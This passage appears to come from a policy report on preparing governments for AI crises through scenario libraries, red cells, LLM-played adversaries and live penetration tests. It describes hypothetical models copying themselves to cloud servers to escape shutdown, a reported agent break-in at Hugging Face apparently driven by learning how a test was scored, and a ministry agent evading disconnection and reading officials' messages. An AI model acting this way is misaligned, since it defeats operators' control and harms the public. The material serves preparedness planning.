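Advocates claim it is easier to work out what a crisis would demand than how probable it is. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. The answers are still partly guesswork, because no state has faced such a crisis and experts may disagree about whether a shutdown would work.

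The last premise is that different crises call for many of the same capabilities, so preparing for a varied set also helps with crises that nobody imagined. The American list supports this, though some of the overlap comes from wording. Almost every crisis needs "coordination", but the people, telephone numbers and laws involved may differ each time.

Critics can also say that the choice of scenarios brings back unstated judgements about probability. If officials give every scenario equal weight, a threat with eight scenarios counts twice as much as one with four. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the make-up of the set implicitly weights the threats, but they argue that planners can at least declare how they built it.

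This reasoning comes from robust decision making, a method for long-term policy that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND and describe in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. The aim is to find a robust strategy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, instead of the optimal strategy for a best guess about the future.

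Suppose a government can fund either a specialist unit for AI-run cyberattacks or a crisis cell with lawyers and engineers on duty day and night. On a ten-point scale, the unit scores 10 in a future dominated by cyberattacks and 1 in any other. The cell scores 7 in the cyber future and 6 in the others. The unit is the better choice only if the chance of the cyber future is above 62.5 per cent. If experts' estimates of that chance run from 20 to 90 per cent, they can't settle which option is better. The cell is the robust choice because it is only 3 points behind the unit in the cyber future and 5 points ahead in the others.

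Lempert and colleagues wanted a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search them for cases where a strategy fails. People would then revise the strategy and search again. When they tried this on global sustainable development, no fixed strategy proved robust, and they favoured strategies that change as new information arrives. They also warned that any small set of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary. That warning applies to most government exercises and to Mengesha and colleagues' attempt to adapt the method to AI.

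### How the August 2026 pilot works

The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control, biological misuse, cyberattack and power concentration, in which AI helps a small group to gain or keep power. For each class, the team chose three axes with two values each:

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse | harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not improved itself recursively |
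| Power concentration | outcome is intended or unintended | actor is authorised or unauthorised | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological misuse | outcome is intended or unintended | actor is authorised or unauthorised | access is concentrated or diffuse |
| Cyberattack | outcome is intended or unintended | access is concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, or cells, per class. The hospital attack described earlier belongs in the cyber cell for an intended outcome, diffuse access and AI acting alone. If the outcome is unintended, the scenario might involve defensive AI agents that mistake normal hospital traffic for an attack and shut it down. The government then has no criminal to catch, and the hospitals own the software it wants to stop.

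The team looked for a scenario to fill each cell and chose the most severe one when several fitted. Four classes of eight scenarios would make 32, but the paper gives the library's total as both 28 and 29.

A capability in the pilot is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute", which here means cutting off computing power. Raters judge each capability in each scenario with three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

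- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a generally competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
- **Necessary:** there is no realistic substitute, so the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, no different from doing nothing, to 3, changing the course of the crisis on a primary objective.
- **Externalities:** from 1, only financial and operational costs, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

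Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (national) through 2 (global catastrophe) to 3 (existential).

### Rating one capability by hand

The paper doesn't include its individual ratings, but the hospital case shows how the procedure works. The capability is "contain × compute", which here means the power to suspend the attackers' twelve cloud accounts.

The rater first finds the earliest moment when the government would need the capability, know to use it, and be able to reach the target with it. At 09:00 two hospitals have reported intruders, but nobody knows about the cloud accounts. Analysts identify the accounts at 09:15, so the rater assumes the government acts then.

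The capability is applicable. Its effectiveness rating is 3, because suspending the accounts at 09:15 would stop the attack at five hospitals. The rater should note that the rating falls to 2 if the university laboratory is right that the agents can copy themselves to other computers.

It is not necessary, because the AI developer could withdraw its model from the customer who directs the agents. If the attackers were running an open-weight model, no developer could withdraw it, and the answer would probably be yes. Externalities score 2 because one of the accounts runs radiotherapy bookings for three hospitals.

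For deployability, the rater looks for the last moment before the capability becomes less effective or more harmful. In this case that is just before 10:30, when the agents reach the twentieth hospital and the ambulance service can no longer cope. Without an exercise, the rater would have to guess whether the government could improvise the capability by then. In the functional exercise, the government did not finish suspending the accounts until 11:05, so the answer is no.

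The scenario's severity is 1. The team then applies decision rules, each of which represents a strategy that a government might adopt:

| Rule | Condition | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | passes |
| Decisive-only | effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | passes |
| Do-no-harm | effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | fails |
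| Load-bearing | necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | fails |
| Worst-case | necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | fails |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Ministers who disagree about how much harm to accept can therefore use the same ratings and compare the results.

Deployability may be the most useful rating for choosing an exercise, though none of the rules uses it. Planners can identify capabilities that many scenarios need and governments cannot improvise, then choose the scenario that tests the most of them.

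### What the pilot found

Coordination helped in most crises but rarely decided the outcome. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most rules, but under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, about one of the 28. Containing an AI system's deployment had the highest share under that rule, at 32 per cent.

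Loss-of-control scenarios demanded the most from the government. Some needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any. In 62 per cent of pairings between a loss-of-control scenario and a capability, the government needed the capability and could not improvise it. The figure was 57 per cent for power concentration, 38 per cent for biological misuse and 36 per cent for cyberattack, where existing institutions could do more.

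These results are weak, and Mengesha and colleagues call them tentative. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments per rater, each with five parts. Their preference for severe scenarios probably also raised the number of capabilities that looked indispensable. The agreement between the five rules is less surprising than it seems, because all of them require an effectiveness of at least 2, which favors capabilities that help in many scenarios.

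The pilot weakens Hammond's objection about capacity. Four people assembled a varied library in a few months, so a government could develop more than one scenario per risk. Rating all the scenarios takes the most effort, but exercise planners can skip most of that work.

The number of indispensable capabilities also varied as much within a threat class as between classes. This is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the influenza case, in which British officials chose the right threat but too narrow a version of it. A sensible compromise is to use rough judgements of likelihood and impact to decide which threats get ministers' time, and to use the pilot's axes to vary the scenario between exercises.

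### Possible worlds and crises

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also describes varied futures without estimating their likelihood, but its scenarios are conditions that might hold in 2030 rather than emergencies. In Slow Burn, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and humans are still involved in most tasks, while in Transformation Economy, job losses are widespread. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some pursue hidden goals while controlling critical systems.

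The office built its original 2023 scenarios from five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 update uses six uncertainties.

The worlds contain no British policy response, because the office wants departments to test their own policies against them. For the same reason, officials can't run them unchanged as exercises. Take-Off, for example, has no first report, deadline or decision for a particular minister. The office asks departments to write their own stress-test stories, and an exercise planner has to add these missing parts.

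It helps to run the same incident in two of the worlds. In Slow Burn, the hospitals' defensive AI might contain the attack while lawyers prepare the order to the cloud provider. In Open Frontier, the attackers might use an open-weight model and move between providers in several countries. If the plan works only in Slow Burn, ministers learn which assumption it depends on.

Mengesha and colleagues checked their library against the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two. But most did not fit Slow Burn, so an official who expects AI progress to slow would find much of the library irrelevant, and the argument about likelihood would start again.

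Scenario sets also go out of date. The Government Office for Science published its first set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the developments that will trigger a review.

### Sudden and slow crises

Most exercise scenarios begin with an event. Mengesha and colleagues preferred threats with clear triggers or tangible harms because these make it easier to say when a crisis starts and where a government could intervene. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorted twelve loss-of-control scenarios by their severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They left out human disempowerment, the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, because it was too uncertain for their method. Planners also have a psychological reason to favour events, since research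 cited by Lempert and colleagues shows that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to stories in which small changes accumulate.

Slow harms are hard to build an exercise around for practical reasons too. Suppose that over five years a benefits ministry hands more and more of its decisions to an AI system, and the staff who could decide a case themselves leave. Each step saves money and looks reasonable. There is no single event to start the exercise with, and no emergency plan applies. The remedy might be a hiring programme, which an evaluator can't observe in an afternoon.

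The players also know that the exercise is about AI, so they will notice the problem within minutes, whereas the real danger is that nobody notices it. Organisers could hide the problem in an exercise about something else, such as the ministry's budget. Each turn might cover six months, and evaluators would record when somebody first objects. Even then, the result would depend on the designers' guess about how quickly dependence grows.

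Some slow problems may not suit a crisis exercise. The pilot includes a scenario about the concentration of power, called Winning the AGI Race (AGI is AI with the full range of human abilities). None of the 13 rated capabilities was indispensable in that scenario. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list is missing something or the problem is not an emergency response problem.

Planners should choose a sudden crisis when the outcome depends on what officials do within hours or days, as in the hospital attack. A slow crisis is better if the hard part is deciding when to intervene, though a series of policy workshops may suit it more than a timed exercise.

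Organisers can also make a slow harm part of the background to a sudden crisis. Hallett found that widespread ill-health, widening health inequalities and stretched public services had left the UK more vulnerable before the pandemic. In the hospital exercise, the organisers could specify that nurses at ten hospitals have never run a ward on paper records. The health ministry's instruction to disconnect would then be dangerous at those ten, and officials would have to find out which they are.

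## Who plays the adversary and who challenges the plan

The hospital exercise described earlier has a red cell, the people who decide what the attackers do. If the planners gave that job to a spare colleague with a list of attacks written in advance, the players would face only attacks the planners had already thought of.

A red cell needs its own aims to be more informative than a list. Criminals who attack hospitals want a ransom, so they might stop at eight hospitals and negotiate. A red cell that only wanted to put the crisis centre under pressure would never do that. The red cell should also know only what the real attackers would know. Real attackers would see the cloud provider suspend an account, but not the evaluators' 75-minute target. A red cell that knows the target may save its best move for minute 70. The red cell must also be free to surprise the players. If the attackers'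 obvious reply to a suspension is to move to a provider abroad, the red cell must be able to do that, even though the planners invited only one provider.

Organisers and red cells tend to disagree over the use of surprise, because an effective surprise can ruin a schedule that took years to arrange. This happened in the United States in 2002.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command, then the part of the US military that developed new ways of fighting, ran the Millennium Challenge exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, alongside computer-simulated forces. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American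 forces could win quickly by studying an enemy as a whole system and applying military, diplomatic and economic pressure together.

In the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, Blue was the American side and Red was a Gulf country. The scenario was set in 2007, and a rogue general controlled the country's south and some disputed islands. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general and gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon declassified part of that account in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

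Van Riper had his own aims and limited information. Another player acted as the head of Red's government, and the two hid their intentions from each other. Technicians cut the links between Van Riper's computer and Blue's data and filtered the workstations that tracked his units. He followed the war through a simulated news channel, his staff's briefings and conversations with the other player.

He also used what a real enemy would have known about the United States. American forces could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers direct aircraft with flashing lights. Even so, the control group assumed that once Blue had bombed his communications he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap, and it changed its mind only after detailed briefings.

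By the morning of 27 July, Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired that day, ignored two attempts to open talks and sent a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf. Van Riper decided that war was coming and attacked first, by air and sea and with missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed losses that included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group reduced the losses on that list to four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the group worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

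Red's freedom shrank further after that. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers planned to switch off air defences that threatened the route of a parachute drop. Van Riper said he would use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, and the director refused, saying this did not fit the general's character. A week later, Blue lacked the forces to take four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors never found the general, and controllers scripted his location each day until a scheduled raid killed him.

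Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge had some value as training, but that nobody could credibly use it to assess the new concepts.

### The organisers' case

General William Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, replied to these criticisms at a press briefing recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed the simulation for part of the result. The real ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the computer placed the simulated fleet beside them, in view of the shore. The navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because those defences kept firing at simulated commercial traffic.

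Kernan also had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole event. In a real war, commanders who found nerve gas on a landing zone would wait or land elsewhere, but he could do neither. He argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The command wanted to see how new headquarters and planning tools worked, so the simulated war had to last long enough for people to use them. For instance, controllers forced one risky raid because they cared more about watching a commander plan at short notice than about whether the raid succeeded.

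It was reasonable to restart the war after Red had done so much damage, because it was only the fourth day and sending everyone home would have wasted most of the money and the troops' time. But the later battles still can't be treated as evidence. If controllers decide which air defences work, a successful parachute drop shows only that the planes arrived and the soldiers jumped, not that they would have survived.

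Kernan's point about the ships also weakens Van Riper's most famous result. If the computer put the fleet in an unrealistic place, the losses are poor evidence of how many ships a real attack would sink. But the ships' position does not explain Blue's failure to act on signs of the attack. Earlier in July, an intelligence assessment had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit an important ship with several kinds of weapon at once. On 26 July, Van Riper rehearsed his attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft and saw no reaction from Blue.

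After the game, Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two whose benefits Van Riper had been unable to see. This doesn't quite fit the story people often tell, in which the command rigged the game to prove itself right.

Organisers can keep most of the value of a surprise if they record its result before they reset anything. Suppose that at 10:05 in the hospital exercise, the red cell moves its agents to a cloud provider in another country. The director asks the players what they would do, nobody has an answer, and the evaluators record this as a finding. The director then tells the red cell to stay on the original twelve accounts, so that the provider's engineer can still practise suspending them. The after-action report gives both results and notes that the director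 arranged the second. Agreeing on the red cell's limits in writing beforehand, with a reason for each, also helps. Van Riper learned about several of his limits only when he ran into them.

### Outsiders who challenge the plan

A red cell finds weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. It would probably have missed the main flaw in Britain's pandemic planning, because a virus has no strategy and the large 2016 exercise assumed the disease would be influenza. A plan red team is better suited to finding this kind of flaw, since its members can question assumptions before anyone writes a scenario.

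In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), Hallett attributes the flaw in the UK's pandemic planning partly to groupthink, in which members of a group come to share the same concerns and the same view of them. Officials, ministers and experts agreed that the country was well prepared and that a plan for influenza would do for any pandemic. They gave little thought to whether measures to slow a disease would work. Praise from abroad made the agreement harder to question. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second in the world for health security, and first for rapid response to an epidemic.

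Many witnesses blamed groupthink, including the former prime minister David Cameron. Two, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected the idea. Hallett accepts that the word only describes an outcome. She says this outcome came about because nobody outside the system had the job of challenging the advice, and few ministers asked hard questions about it.

She recommended that all four UK governments bring in red teams from outside government and the civil service. Outsiders see the plan afresh and can criticise it without worrying that colleagues will damage their careers. She also wanted the teams to include some people who don't know the subject but are good at analysing an argument. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary during the 2016 exercise, gave the inquiry an example of what a non-expert can contribute. In it, officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive care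 bed in the country, which they said would save more lives overall. He refused, and the government went on to write new protocols for making such decisions.

In January 2025 the UK government agreed that red teams were effective and promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability. It did not promise to recruit the teams from outside, which was half of the inquiry's recommendation. It gave outsiders other roles instead. Eight standing groups of experts, each with an independent chair, would review the national risk assessment. In its July update, the UK government (2025) added panels with outside chairs to examine plans for the largest emergencies and rejected the inquiry's proposal for a permanent statutory body.

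The new red team's first major task was the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, the government's internal check on whether it could cope with its own worst-case assumptions. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, this was the first such assessment with a dedicated red-team function. With support from the Government Office for Science, the team held sessions on all 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is now acting on the "systemic findings", but doesn't list them or name the participants.

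That makes it hard to judge how tough the challenge was. Civil servants can be good critics of each other's plans, and they know where the weak points usually are. But they may later need a job in the department whose plan they are reviewing, which is partly why Hallett wanted outsiders.

Using outsiders to challenge AI plans can create a conflict of interest, because many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them. A government could ask them to explain the technology to the red team without giving them a vote on its conclusions.

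### When the challengers are wrong

The best-known outside review in American intelligence went badly. In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let three teams of outsiders review the same secret material as the government's own analysts. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic aims, and is the one people now usually call "Team B".

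Pipes's team complained, fairly, that the analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But the team's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was 235, as Cahn (1993) recounts in *Team B*. The team also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found no evidence of one but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway, which made the claim hard to disprove.

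A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 criticised the choice of members, who came from one end of the range of opinion. Pipes kept defending the review as a necessary correction to analysts who saw the Soviet Union as a mirror image of the United States. His argument has some merit, since the same habit led the controllers of Millennium Challenge to expect Van Riper to use a satellite phone. But a team can show that an assumption is unsafe without replacing it with a more confident one.

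Like Team B, the 2011 reviewers of the bin Laden intelligence leaned toward the wrong conclusion, doubting that he was in the compound. They did little harm because they gave the president a specific doubt to weigh alongside the other evidence. Team B produced a rival assessment of the whole Soviet threat, which readers could accept or reject but could not easily check.

A government appointing a red team to challenge its AI plan could easily choose members who all share one view. Members who all expect AI systems to escape human control within two years will find the plan hopelessly weak, while members who all think loss of control is science fiction will find that it wastes money. It would be better to appoint people who disagree, and to have them state what evidence would change their minds about each objection. The planners should then reply in writing, so that ministers see the objection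 and the answer together.

### Playing an AI system

Van Riper had spent a career in command, and his staff had a character sketch of the general he was playing and lists of the weapons that Red could plausibly own. Nobody has anything similar for an AI system that acts against its operators, because such a system has no doctrine or biography and no player has experience of being one.

Designers can draw on two kinds of evidence, evaluations and incident reports. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as how long a task it can finish or whether it can copy itself to another computer. Incident reports describe what AI systems did when something went wrong. They are especially useful on motives, which designers are otherwise likely to borrow from films. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR (August 2026) found that the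 agents' main motive seemed to be learning how a test was scored.

The red cell needs this evidence in a form it can use quickly, such as a behaviour sheet of about a page that lists the system's task, what it can see, what it can do and how fast. Each line cites a source or is marked "assumed", so that players who object to a move can check its basis.

In a variation on the hospital case, the dangerous agent belongs to the health ministry. Its task is to keep patient records available at all sixty hospitals. It can read the ministry's email and open cloud accounts, and it acts within seconds. When officials tell engineers to disconnect an infected server, the agent copies the records to a new account abroad to keep them available. Because it has no grudge against anyone, officials will lose time if they try to work out what it wants from them. If they ask what task it was given, they may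 find that they can change that task.

A red cell playing this agent could realistically read the players' messages, which would be cheating in an ordinary exercise. The players might not think to switch to the telephone until the agent had frustrated two or three of their plans.

People who play an AI system will probably make it too human by giving it anger or pride, having it bargain, and putting it in one place where the other players can corner it. Officials then practise deterrence and negotiation, which may be useless against a system with a thousand copies and nothing to lose. The red cell also needs time to think, which the AI system would not need. Designers can partly solve the delay by preparing the system's likely replies in advance, so that a controller can release one within seconds of the government's move. They should still keep some human traits, because language models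 learn from human writing and can lie, flatter and plead well enough to divide a room of officials.

If the AI system foresees every move and can break into anything, players learn that their decisions don't matter, and some will dismiss the whole scenario. Before the exercise, designers can check whether any realistic set of decisions would lead to a tolerable outcome. If they can't find one, they may have made the system too strong, or they may have described a crisis that no government could handle once it had begun. In the second case, a workshop on prevention would be a better use of the ministers' time.

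Making the AI system too weak may be the worst error in designing an exercise, because it leaves players the most reassured. They order a shutdown, for example, and it works. Designers can make this error even when they rely on good tests, because models improve quickly and the results soon understate what the models can do.

Designers can play the scenario twice, once against a system with the abilities that evaluators have measured and once against a system with the abilities the designers expect in a year. If the ministry's plan works against the first system but fails against the second, officials know roughly how long they have to improve it, although that estimate is only as good as the forecast.

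### Language models in the red cell

Having an AI model play the AI system would solve the problem of speed, but a model told to act as a rogue AI may well imitate the rogue AIs of fiction, which the behaviour sheet is supposed to prevent. There is more evidence on whether a model can play a human adversary. This would be useful to organisers because few people can convincingly play a foreign leadership, and each has their own biases.

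In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran an exercise in which an AI model played the adversary. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. Officers and attachés from twelve NATO countries had thirty minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. ChatGPT 4.0, an ordinary commercial model that was no longer among the best available, played Russia for five turns. A human gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

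The institute prompted the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of different institutions, with the most weight on Putin's regime. Certain events changed the weights slightly. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if Nato used force. The prompt also penalised escalation, based on the risks of Nato retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

The model created difficult problems for the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the Nato players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. A list of injects could have produced the same events only if its writer had guessed that Norway would try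 to board.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia were less convinced by how the opponent behaved. The model never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and its plans always worked smoothly, without the delays and corruption that trouble real Russian operations. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy, and basing a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that does not provide for one. The Latvian attaché spotted the second error during play.

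Some of this was due to the prompt. The institute acknowledges that a penalty for escalation rewards caution and that the prompt described Putin's importance but not his temperament. The game also had no human red cell for comparison. The experts judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible, and a human player might have received many of the same complaints.

An earlier experiment did compare models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than a hundred national security experts and to OpenAI models of the time. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed in many of the individual actions they chose. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the imaginary players were unnaturally polite to each other, and describing them in the prompt as pacifists or as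 aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious defect in a role-player, and the attachés noticed a similar problem a year later.

Those models are now old, but later work gives more reasons for care. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation, and the models often recommended milder actions for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. A similar bias might help explain why Russia was well behaved in the Arctic game. But when three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game, and none ever chose to give way.

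Newer models may be more aggressive, but the set-ups probably account for much of the difference. The Arctic prompt penalised escalation, while Payne's models chose from a range of actions up to and including nuclear war. If the rules can determine whether the adversary acts cautiously or risks nuclear war, one game with one prompt reveals very little about what Moscow would do. Organisers can find out how much depends on the prompt by varying it and running the game many times overnight, which would be impractical with a human red cell.

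For now, the better arrangement is a human red cell that uses a model to suggest moves. The model can produce twenty replies to a boarding attempt in a minute. A person who knows Russia can then discard implausible ones, such as the gas deal with Poland, and add the threat missing from the model's overly polite replies. Organisers who want to go further should first have a human team and a model play the same scenario, then ask experts to compare the two sets of moves without knowing which is which.

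## Live tests against real systems and AI models

In a tabletop exercise or wargame, a controller might tell a hospital director that intruders have locked the pharmacy system, so the director's staff never have to detect the intrusion. In a live adversary test, testers actually break in, and the defenders may or may not notice. The test can therefore uncover problems that no exercise participant knew about, such as a password in a shared spreadsheet or an alarm that goes to someone who left last year.

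### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the US military ran Eligible Receiver 97, its first large exercise in responding to a computer network attack. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes how a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted the US to change its policies towards them. Most participants had no warning.

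In the exercise, the team only simulated its attacks on power and emergency telephone lines in American cities, basing them on weaknesses that analysts had identified, but it then broke into real Defense Department computers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing, the team's main targets included the Pentagon's command centre and four of the military's major commands. The attackers changed and removed data and interrupted email, using only tools that any hacker could get. In a physical part of the exercise, role-players hijacked a ship at sea.

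The defenders could barely detect the intrusions or work out who was behind them. No organisation was responsible for coordinating the defence of the military's networks, national decisions were too slow to keep up with the attacks, and many legal questions had no answer. A tabletop exercise might have revealed the legal and organisational gaps, but it could not have shown that the red team would get in or that so few people would notice. One of the red team's leaders later said it had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have.

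Much of the record is still secret. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof". That criticism is fair for the power cuts, which never happened and depended on the analysts being right, but much weaker for the military networks, which the team did break into.

The technical follow-up was quick. Slides in the US Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* show that the NSA soon passed on 80 per cent of its list of weaknesses for repair and expected to pass on the rest by 1 August. Specialists scheduled visits to the affected commands within three weeks of the exercise. At that point, staff were still restoring some systems affected by the test.

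The organisational problems took longer to fix. In February 1998, real intruders broke into military computers through a well-known operating system flaw. Officials worried that a hostile state was preparing an attack connected to American operations in the Gulf. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on the attackers, two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the episode confirmed the exercise's findings, because the legal questions were still open and the warning system still did not work.

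In December 1998 the Defense Department created a joint task force to defend its networks, and that task force eventually grew into US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the task force, but the real attack came between the two, so it is hard to know whether the exercise would have been enough by itself.

### Attacking banks with permission

Eligible Receiver was a single event, but financial regulators have since made live testing routine. Their schemes are the most developed model for other sectors.

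The UK's scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a financial firm takes part when its regulator asks it to, when it volunteers or after a serious incident. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It was voluntary, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for some firms. The tests usually take place at least once every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

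The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who must take part and how. It covers the most important banks, the clearing houses and depositories that settle trades, and the largest trading venues and insurers. It also covers payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can excuse a firm if a test would not be justified, or add one that does not meet the thresholds.

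The two schemes go through similar stages:

| Stage | CBEST | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 6 weeks | firm submits the scope within 6 months of notice |
| Threat intelligence | about 10 weeks | typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | about 14 weeks, including planning and review | at least 12 weeks |
| Closure | about 4 weeks | both sides report and replay the attack within 10 weeks |
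| Remediation | regulator follows repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer | firm submits a plan within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

In the threat intelligence stage, a specialist company studies who might attack the firm and what an outsider could learn about it, such as staff names, leaked passwords or an exposed server. The company uses these findings to write the attack scenarios. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the scenarios are fictional but based on real attacks, with a preference for probable attacks over merely possible ones. The European Commission requires at least three scenarios and lets one involve a threat that nobody has seen yet. An EU bank could use that scenario to test how it would cope with next year's AI agents.

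Testers then attack the systems that the firm uses every day. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because security staff would be more alert than usual if they expected it. The testers report to the control team at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in. This saves time, since the testers have a fortnight for a step on which real criminals can spend a year. But the report has to record the leg-up, or readers will think the testers got through the outer defences unaided.

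The testers cannot deliberately interrupt an important service, touch systems outside the agreed scope, or destroy equipment without permission. The UK scheme also excludes physical attacks and attempts to swamp a website with traffic. The testers might gain the access needed to wipe a bank's records, then stop. The test would then show that an attacker could have started the damage, but an exercise would have to cover how well the bank would have recovered.

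When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about the test. Both sides write reports and then replay the attack together, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders saw. In the UK, the testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time. Finally, the firm writes a remediation plan. In the EU, the plan must state the root cause of each finding, the proposed fix, who is responsible for it and the risk of not fixing the problem.

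Neither scheme has a pass mark. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the purpose as learning about strengths and weaknesses. European authorities issue an attestation at the end, but a bank could receive one even if the testers reached every target. DNB, the Dutch central bank, explains that the attestation can serve as proof that the test met the quality requirements.

### Who pays and who sees the results

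The firm hires and pays both the intelligence company and the testers. This keeps the cost off the public budget but gives the testers a reason to please the firm. The Bank of England therefore accredits the companies and requires them to tell the regulator if they suspect manipulation. Its examples of manipulation include a firm leaving its weakest systems out of the scope, warning its security staff, or pressing for a more favourable report. The Bank also encourages firms to change testers between tests. EU firms may sometimes use their own staff as testers, but they must bring in outsiders for at least every third test.

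Only the control team within a British firm sees the final intelligence reports until the whole process is over. The regulator receives the reports with personal information and unnecessary technical details removed, and later publishes an anonymous summary for the whole sector. This protects the firms, because a full report would show attackers how to break in. It also means that officials outside the regulator who write national risk plans learn about common weaknesses without learning which banks have them.

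The latest summary is the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, which covers 13 assessments. It reports 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection. Most of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had not updated or properly configured their computers, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring let testers go unnoticed in the early stages.

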